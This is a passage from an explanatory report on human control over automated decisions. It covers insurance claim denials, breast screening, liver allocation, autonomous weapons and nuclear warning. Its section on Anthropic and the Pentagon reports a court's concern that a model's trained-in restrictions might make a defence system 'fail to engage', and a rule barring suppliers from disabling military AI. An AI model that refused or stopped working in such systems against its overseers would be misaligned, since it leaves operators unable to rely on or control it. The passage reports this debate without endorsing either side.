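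This conclusion is less reassuring than it seems. Near that cut-off, a reviewer who made a fatal change to one correct decision in 1,000 would cause about 65 deaths for every one prevented. The $13 million figure is also based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and many people would object to using it to decide whether a doctor should look at a particular patient's file. For life-and-death decisions, a trial that compares deaths or missed diagnoses under each arrangement is better evidence, because if one arrangement does better on every outcome, nobody needs to agree on a dollar value for preventing a death.

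### Software may approve, but only a person may refuse

Some laws avoid these estimates by sending every refusal to a person and leaving approvals to software. In the last example, the agency would have to review all 5,000 refusals. It would lose £50,000 if the model's 1% estimate was accurate, but gain £150,000 if the true rate was 5% and the reviewers caught every mistake. The rule therefore acts as insurance against a badly calibrated model. It also meets the objection that software should not turn people down.

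California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies this approach to health insurance. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. The law also bars a tool from relying solely on data about groups of other patients. Insurers can still use software to approve requests in seconds.

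The words "delay" and "modify" cover two ways an insurer could withhold care without refusing it. If a patient requested a 30-day stay in a nursing facility, the insurer could leave the request in a queue until the patient gave up, or approve only ten days.

Whether a one-sided rule helps patients still depends on how the person refuses. A complaint against the insurer Cigna alleges that software let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna disputes the allegations. If they are true, having a doctor make every denial helped no patient. On 30 October, the patients asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of three million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

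Some approvals need checking too. An unnecessary operation can injure a patient, and an insurer that reviews only refusals will not learn how often its software approves one.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. About half of its members have traditional Medicare, which the government runs, and the rest have private Medicare Advantage plans from insurers such as UnitedHealth. After a hospital stay, these plans pay for rehabilitation or nursing care for as long as it is medically necessary.

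UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family paid for almost a year of care until he died.

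His estate and other families sued in November 2023. As set out in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth:

- used nH Predict in place of physicians, whatever the treating doctor recommended,
- required employees to follow its criteria or risk losing their jobs,
- knew the tool was inaccurate, because patients who appealed against claim denials won over 90% of the time, and
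- issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, but paid the few claims that came close to reaching a court.

UnitedHealth denies this. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that its staff use the naviHealth tool to suggest care and help families plan.

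No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans. For the same reason, California's act probably does not protect these patients. The ruling did not establish whether the families' account was true, because the judge had to assume at that stage that it was.

The two surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's promises. Its insurance documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about customers' care. If software made those decisions instead, the company may have broken a contract. In effect, the families are trying to enforce a one-sided rule that the insurer wrote for itself.

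In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making" (quoted in National Law Review, *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims*, 2026). The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September the court gave the families' experts until 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines, so the trial may well slip into 2028 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

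The 90% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, which were about 0.2% of the total, or two in every 1,000, according to the complaint. People online often quote it as the tool's error rate, but we can infer almost nothing about the other 998 denials from those two.

Government investigators have better figures, although they did not look at AI. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department, examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

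Out of every 1,000 denials, the insurers reversed 171 and nobody challenged 820. The share of denials that were wrong was therefore between about 17%, if all the unchallenged ones were correct, and 99%, if none were. Some reversals may have followed new paperwork, in which case the first decision was reasonable given what the insurer had seen. But even a rate well below 17% would justify a careful review of every denial. Medicare already required a physician or other suitable professional to review any denial on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issued it.

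The inspector general's figures are slightly worse for naviHealth than for others. NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. If patients appealed equally often everywhere, the reversal rate for all the other denials was still about 92%. So even if the families prove their case, nH Predict probably explains only a small part of the problem. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that a Senate investigation found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' account, but the insurer may have changed its staff or targets in the same period.

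### Paying the company that refuses

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, which means getting approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For more than a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, doctors there must either seek approval first or face a review before Medicare pays. Six companies check the requests with the help of AI.

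Medicare had a real spending problem. Its average payment for skin substitutes, which cover wounds, rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion Medicare spent on the pilot's treatments in 2024. Software that approved every request would not have reduced that spending.

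The pilot requires a licensed clinician only for recommendations that Medicare refuse payment. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes Cohere Health, the company in Texas, as saying its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". Officials there estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try.

However, HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) explains that Medicare pays the companies a percentage of the savings from denied claims. Medicare also penalises them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. As an invented example, suppose a company keeps 10% of the savings on a $1,000 injection. It earns $100 from a wrongful refusal if nobody appeals. If 18% of patients appeal and win, as in the nursing-facility figures, the company still earns an average of $82 per wrongful refusal,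 and Medicare would have to charge it about $460 per lost appeal to cancel that out. A rule that only a person may refuse gives much less protection when that person's employer profits from refusals.

Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other treatments by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said the study could not show whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care. It also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the paperwork, because any approval process tends to reduce treatment.

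Delays can have some of the same effects as a refusal. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, said he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned only at the clinic that he now needed approval. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, although the pilot's target is 72 hours. Abe Sutton, who runs the Medicare office in charge, said the aim was to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

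As of November 2026 the pilot was still running and Medicare planned to extend it to more treatments, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Senate Democrats tried to end it in the summer but lost on a party-line vote. Internal records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrections within three months of the launch. Medicare also plans to exempt doctors with a good record. That is a referral rule too, and a sensible one, because it saves reviews for the doctors whose requests are most likely to be wrong.

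### One radiologist or two

Breast screening gives the best evidence that a machine can choose which cases people should look at. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Each reads hundreds a week, most of which show no cancer, and many countries have too few radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one person read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

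The makers designed the scale so that each score covers roughly a tenth of scans. Reading 90% of scans once and 10% twice takes 1.1 readings per woman on average instead of two. That is a cut of 45%, close to the 44% the trial measured.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
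| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers found between screenings matter because many are fast-growing or ones the radiologists missed. The 12% fall was not statistically significant, so the trial shows that dropping about nine in ten second readings did no harm on this measure, but not that it helped.

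The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next round, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and describes this as a sign of real benefit. Catching such tumours early could save lives, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding out how many would take years of data on deaths.

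The routing works because cancers are concentrated in the high scores. In Norwegian data, the software version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected. If the same held in Sweden, a second reader would see one of these cancers in about every 23 scans scored 10, and one in every 1,400 other scans. The trial didn't need to assign a numerical value to a missed cancer, because the software only had to rank scans well enough for radiologists to spend their second readings on those most likely to show cancer.

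The trial tested the routing and the marks on the scans together, so the marks may account for much of the gain in detection. The score also depends on the software version. In the Norwegian data, a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but each version gave a 10 to only about 45% of cancers that appeared between screenings. Updating the software therefore changes which women get a second reader, so a hospital should check its results again after an update.

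The software can also be used alongside two radiologists instead of replacing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. It avoids the anchoring described earlier but does not reduce the number of readings, so it suits programmes with enough radiologists.

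### One liver and many patients

The Swedish software determines who gets extra attention, and a radiologist still reviews the case of a woman with a low score. Organ transplants are different because there are not enough organs. A one-sided rule cannot help here, just as it could not help with the 20 places on the recruiter's shortlist.

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, began using the Transplant Benefit Score to offer most livers from brain-dead donors to adults with chronic liver disease. Until then, it offered these livers to transplant centres, whose doctors chose a patient. Under the new scheme, a computer used 21 facts about each patient and seven about the donor to predict how long the patient would live over the next five years with the transplant and without it. The patient with the largest difference got the first offer.

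The five-year limit had a large effect because the score ignored any years gained after the fifth. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for three of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a 62-year-old would live for two without one and 4.2 with one. Their scores are the years gained, 1.5 and 2.2, so the liver goes to the older patient. Over a whole lifetime, the younger patient might have gained 25 years and the older one 11.

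Age also raises the predicted risk of dying without a transplant, which makes older patients appear to need one more. In 2023 a liver specialist in Birmingham told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In 2024 a modelling study by Edinburgh researchers in The Lancet Healthy Longevity found that the score favoured patients aged 60 and over at the expense of those aged 25 to 49. The researchers also noted that after the score was introduced, deaths on the waiting list had fallen in the short term and death rates had evened out across age groups.

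Those lower death rates are a strong argument against simply giving the choice back to doctors. When each centre chose, a patient's chances depended partly on where they lived and who was on duty. Requiring a doctor to approve each offer would probably not have revealed the age problem, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of offers.

People can add more by deciding what the score should measure. Data cannot settle whether it is fairer to count five years or 20, or whether a young person who has had less life should come first. A longer horizon would also disadvantage some patients, since a 62-year-old might then rarely reach the top of the list. Doctors, patients and the public can debate that choice before anyone knows which patients it will affect, which they cannot do once a donor liver has perhaps 12 hours left.

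A person is also useful when the score leaves out something about a particular patient. In the United States, where a formula also ranks liver patients, a transplant team can ask a national board of volunteer specialists for a higher score if the formula understates how urgent a case is. The board helps patients whose illness the formula measures badly, including some with liver cancer. But each exception moves other patients down the list, and the specialists vote without seeing those patients' files.

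## Human control over the use of force

Doctors have hours to place a donor liver, but soldiers may have only a few minutes to decide on an attack, and a ship's crew under missile fire has seconds. Because of this time pressure, armed forces have automated parts of an attack for decades, and AI now lets them automate the rest.

### The steps of an attack

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. They divide it in different ways, but six steps are enough for this section. A person can be involved at any step, and needs different knowledge at each.

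| Step | What happens | What a person at this step must know |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors pick up an object or signal | What the sensors miss, and how often they raise false alarms |
| Identify | A person or program decides what it is | How strong and recent the evidence is, and what else could look the same |
| Select | The force picks this target over others | Its military value, and who is nearby |
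| Approve | Someone authorises the strike | All of the above, and the alternatives, including waiting |
| Strike | The weapon travels to the target and hits it | Whether the scene has changed, and whether the weapon can still turn away |
| Assess | The force works out what it hit | Who died, and how that compares with the forecast |

Under the laws of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. No treaty yet explicitly requires a person to make each of these checks.

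Most of the public debate is about the fourth step, approval, but the person approving an attack depends on the first three. If software labels a truck as military and the officer sees only the label and one blurred picture, the officer has no basis for disagreeing. An officer who can also call a scout or watch the previous ten minutes of video might notice children climbing down from the back. The last step, finding out who was killed, matters for the next attack because without it a force won't learn how often its software is wrong.

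Where a drone is used matters as much as its software, because the proportion of vehicles that are military varies from place to place. Suppose a drone recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. On a road network with 20 military trucks and 1,980 civilian vehicles, it would target 18 military trucks and about 40 civilian vehicles, so about 70% of its targets would be civilian. On a stretch of front line with 20 of each, it would target 18 military trucks and, on average, fewer than one civilian vehicle. The commander's decision about where to send the drone therefore greatly affects the risk to civilians.

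### Weapons that choose and software that proposes

An autonomous weapon carries out the steps from detection to strike by itself. The commander still decides where and when to launch it and against what kind of target, but does not know which particular truck or person it will hit.

Many drones that people call autonomous only steer themselves to a target that a pilot has picked on the video feed. The software takes over for the last few hundred metres in case jamming cuts the radio link. The US military classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

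Decision-support systems detect, identify and rank targets, but a person approves each strike, which a pilot or an ordinary bomb then carries out. The US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. That is one target every 86 seconds. It is hard to judge the quality of the review from this rate alone, because the time available for each target depends on how many teams worked in parallel. Fifty teams would have had over an hour for each target, while two would have had less than three minutes.

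International talks on autonomous weapons mostly leave out software that proposes targets, because a person formally makes the decision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system and that regulators should treat it as one. It is hard to decide which software would count, since a spreadsheet of enemy positions also helps to select targets. Distinguishing assistive from decisive use seems more helpful than distinguishing weapons from software. For example, an officer who approves every proposal unread has given the software as much control as an autonomous weapon would have.

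### When a person is too slow

Some autonomous weapons are already in routine use. Since about 1980, US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without human approval. If a missile flying at 700 metres a second appears over the horizon 28 kilometres away, it arrives in 40 seconds. In that time, a sailor who needs 15 seconds to approve each shot could approve only two, too few to stop eight missiles.

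Speed is not the only reason few people object to these weapons. They fire at missiles, which are always military and have nobody on board. The crew switches the gun on when it expects an attack, watches it and can turn it off. The gun defends only the space around the ship, and if it doesn't fire, the missile usually hits. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons reflects this reasoning. It does not require its special review for supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, provided they target objects and not people.

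Lethal mistakes still happen when people supervise weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification.

Human control does not guarantee a correct decision. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, because they believed it was a fighter descending to attack them. The ship's own system had recorded the aircraft climbing.

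The argument from speed is therefore strong for intercepting missiles but much weaker for bombing a house or a parked truck, where the attacker usually chooses the time. Fights against drone swarms, some backed by crews or infantry, fall between the two. The armed forces of several countries expect such fights to become the usual case.

### Three ways to draw the line

Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require a person to understand the weapon, know the circumstances of the particular attack, and either be able to stop it in time or have limited it tightly beforehand.

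Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets the US standard that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Anyone who wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. "Appropriate" judgment could mean approving each shot, or deciding carefully beforehand where to send the weapon.

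In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the department on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon had announced no new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Senator Ruben Gallego had warned in a letter to the department that hastily fielded weapons might kill American troops by mistake. The United States could also lose bases or overflight rights in allied countries after an accident, and Gallego (2026) pointed out that this would give an enemy a reason to trick the weapons into causing one.

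The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes limits on the weapon and its targets instead of a standard for the person using it. Anews reports that it wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its suggested restrictions include limiting the type of target, the area and the length of time, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. The truck-hunting drone described earlier shows why limits on area matter so much. The ban on targeting people rests partly on the dignity argument and partly on how hard it is to recognise who may lawfully be killed. A tank is recognisably a military object, but a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected, and a civilian such as a farmer may carry a rifle.

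The three standards give different answers for four invented but realistic cases.

| Case | Meaningful human control | US directive (2023 text) | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while the crew watches | Usually satisfied | Allowed without senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Drone hunts tanks in a small area for 20 minutes without a radio link | Disputed | Allowed after senior review | Allowed within limits, if predictable |
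| Drone attacks anyone it finds in a field | Not satisfied | Allowed after senior review, if lawful | Banned |
| Software lists people to bomb and an officer approves each in 20 seconds | Not satisfied | No senior review | Not covered |

The Red Cross rule would be the easiest to apply, because an outsider can often tell what a weapon is built to attack. But it doesn't cover the last case. Meaningful human control does, though it is hard to prove whether an officer truly considered a target.

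### What is known about Lavender

The last case resembles what journalists have reported from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

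According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved its lists for general use. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and often bombed people at home because they were easiest to find there.

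If the figures are right, the system wrongly identified about 3,700 of the 37,000 people as militants. The officers mentioned police and rescue workers, relatives of militants and people with the same name. Nearly all would be men, so the 20-second check would miss them. Checking the whole list at that speed would take about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work for one officer.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal definition.

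Both sides agree that the system exists and that officers used its output. They disagree about whether it labelled people as militants and how much people checked its output. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but they are anonymous, and no outsider has published the system's records. The army's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by the head of AI at its signals intelligence unit, who said that machine learning had helped to find Hamas missile commanders in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. Software probably scored people as suspects, but it is much less certain how common the 20-second approvals were.

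In the terms used earlier, Lavender's use was decisive if the officers are right and assistive if the army is right. It was not an autonomous weapon in either case, so a treaty banning such weapons would not have affected it.

### Autonomous killings in Ukraine

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes two weapons reported to attack in Ukraine without a person choosing the target.

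In 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. His account is plausible because the technology exists, but it is weak evidence that no person selected the victims, since he has a commercial interest in the claim and it became public about two years after the attack.

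The second case is better established. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

This shows that an autonomous weapon killed civilians, but not that AI mistook them for a target. The drone hit an obstacle, as a badly aimed cruise missile might. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. As with stray shells, the legal question is usually whether the attacker took feasible precautions. But here nobody was watching, so nobody could have steered the drone away when the building appeared.

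When a drone loses its radio link, there may be no record of what it saw. Even if investigators recover a chip from the wreckage, they may not know why the drone attacked or whether a pilot approved the target before contact was lost. This problem will probably become more common. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

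### The military case against binding limits

Jamming is the most practical reason armed forces give for refusing a treaty. A drone that needs its pilot's approval is useless if the enemy can cut the link, and the radio signals can also reveal the pilot's location. Requiring a person to approve every strike would therefore favor the side that is better at jamming.

Large numbers of cheap drones also create pressure to reduce human control, because a force with one pilot per drone runs out of pilots long before it runs out of drones. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive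 enemy weapons with cheap ones.

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and Bloomberg journalists saw the unpublished text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine foresees a move from humans who start each action (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). The doctrine also warns that fast wars and AI-armed enemies may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes its current practice rather than the plan.

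Military planners also doubt that their opponents would keep to a treaty. The UK defence ministry is considering whether to lift its requirement that humans always choose targets, and a UK official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Cheating would be easy because a software setting can determine whether a drone waits for human approval, so inspectors could examine every drone in a factory and learn little.

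Others argue that the laws of war are enough, because they already prohibit indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon remains responsible for taking precautions. They say a new treaty would mainly restrict armies that already obey existing treaties, and might forbid weapons that would save civilians. Earlier in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent such errors, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

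Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that last-minute human approval is the least reliable safeguard. If soldiers hear that a white van may be carrying explosives and a white van appears, whoever decides has to weigh the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of killing an innocent driver. Santoro thinks commanders should settle that balance in advance and build it into the system, because a frightened or exhausted operator will strike a different balance every time. He argues that engineers can give a model the cues an operator relies on, such as the van's route, and that a situation too strange for the model is probably also too strange for a person with a few seconds to think. In his view, people should set the rules beforehand and then watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong.

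The evidence on rushed human reviewers mostly supports Santoro's argument, but the argument assumes that the operator knows no more than the machine. That is often true in a firefight but seldom in a planned strike, where an officer can wait an hour or send another drone to look. Watching for patterns of mistakes is also slow. If a fault raises the share of wrong strikes from 5% to 15%, the expected number of mistakes in the first 20 strikes rises only from one to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The monitor would also learn of the mistakes only if somebody had assessed each strike.

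Santoro's argument also works against part of the military's position. Commanders can set the balance in advance only if the weapon behaves as they expect, which is a good reason to ban unpredictable weapons.

The hardest objection to answer is that some states would cheat. Supporters of a treaty point to the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, which many states have kept even though others have not. However, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. States seem to keep such bans until they feel threatened by a state that never joined. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people might last longer than a general one, because armies could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, missiles and drones.

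### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In early September 2026 a group of government experts worked on draft rules for combat AI. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian delegates removed several of the rules on the last day, in a closed session of about 15 hours. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays the Post's story, the draft lost its requirements that systems behave "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify any target identified by AI before a strike. Glavcom adds that each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, twice as many as the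 others, and made changes faster than smaller delegations could respond.

The deleted items are close to what the Red Cross and the campaigners want most. The predictability requirement would have ruled out weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee, and the verification rule would have covered software like Lavender as well as weapons.

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit killing without human control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the meeting instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, without committing to make it binding. The experts may recommend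 that it become a binding protocol, but the same states can block it again in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, since the members had never before agreed to write an instrument. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

Those states could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had failed to produce bans. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Without them, a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind few of the countries that are furthest ahead in building such weapons. It could still influence what arms companies in the other countries make and what their armies buy. Waiting for consensus gives the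 most heavily armed states a veto over the wording, and the events of September showed how they use it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no treaty in place, one of the firmest limits on the US military came from a supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

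Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, chief executive Dario Amodei argued, today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for them. He also argued that a human should make the final decision to use force. He accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and said the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

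In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, a label the government had mostly reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, ruling that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it truly feared sabotage.

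On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to MeriTalk, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

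Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and questions. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but the broader restrictions that Lin blocked remain blocked. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

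The dispute extends the earlier argument about officials who refuse orders to software. A limit trained into a model can remain in place when commanders change, and a government can't intimidate software. But voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a model that stops working during an attack could get soldiers killed. The June memorandum settles the matter for future contracts by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, subject to waivers.

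A legislated limit would avoid both problems, since elected politicians would set it and it would apply to every supplier. In June 2026 a Senate committee added to the annual defence bill an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House version left more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association described the Senate provisions' path through Congress as uncertain (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

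### Nuclear launch

Governments agree most about human control over nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

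Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to pass on the warning, and his superiors might also have doubted it. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a very tense point in the Cold War.

Doubt was the right response because, as with the fraud model, the base rate was low. Suppose the chance of a surprise American attack on any given day was one in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Even if it never missed a real attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

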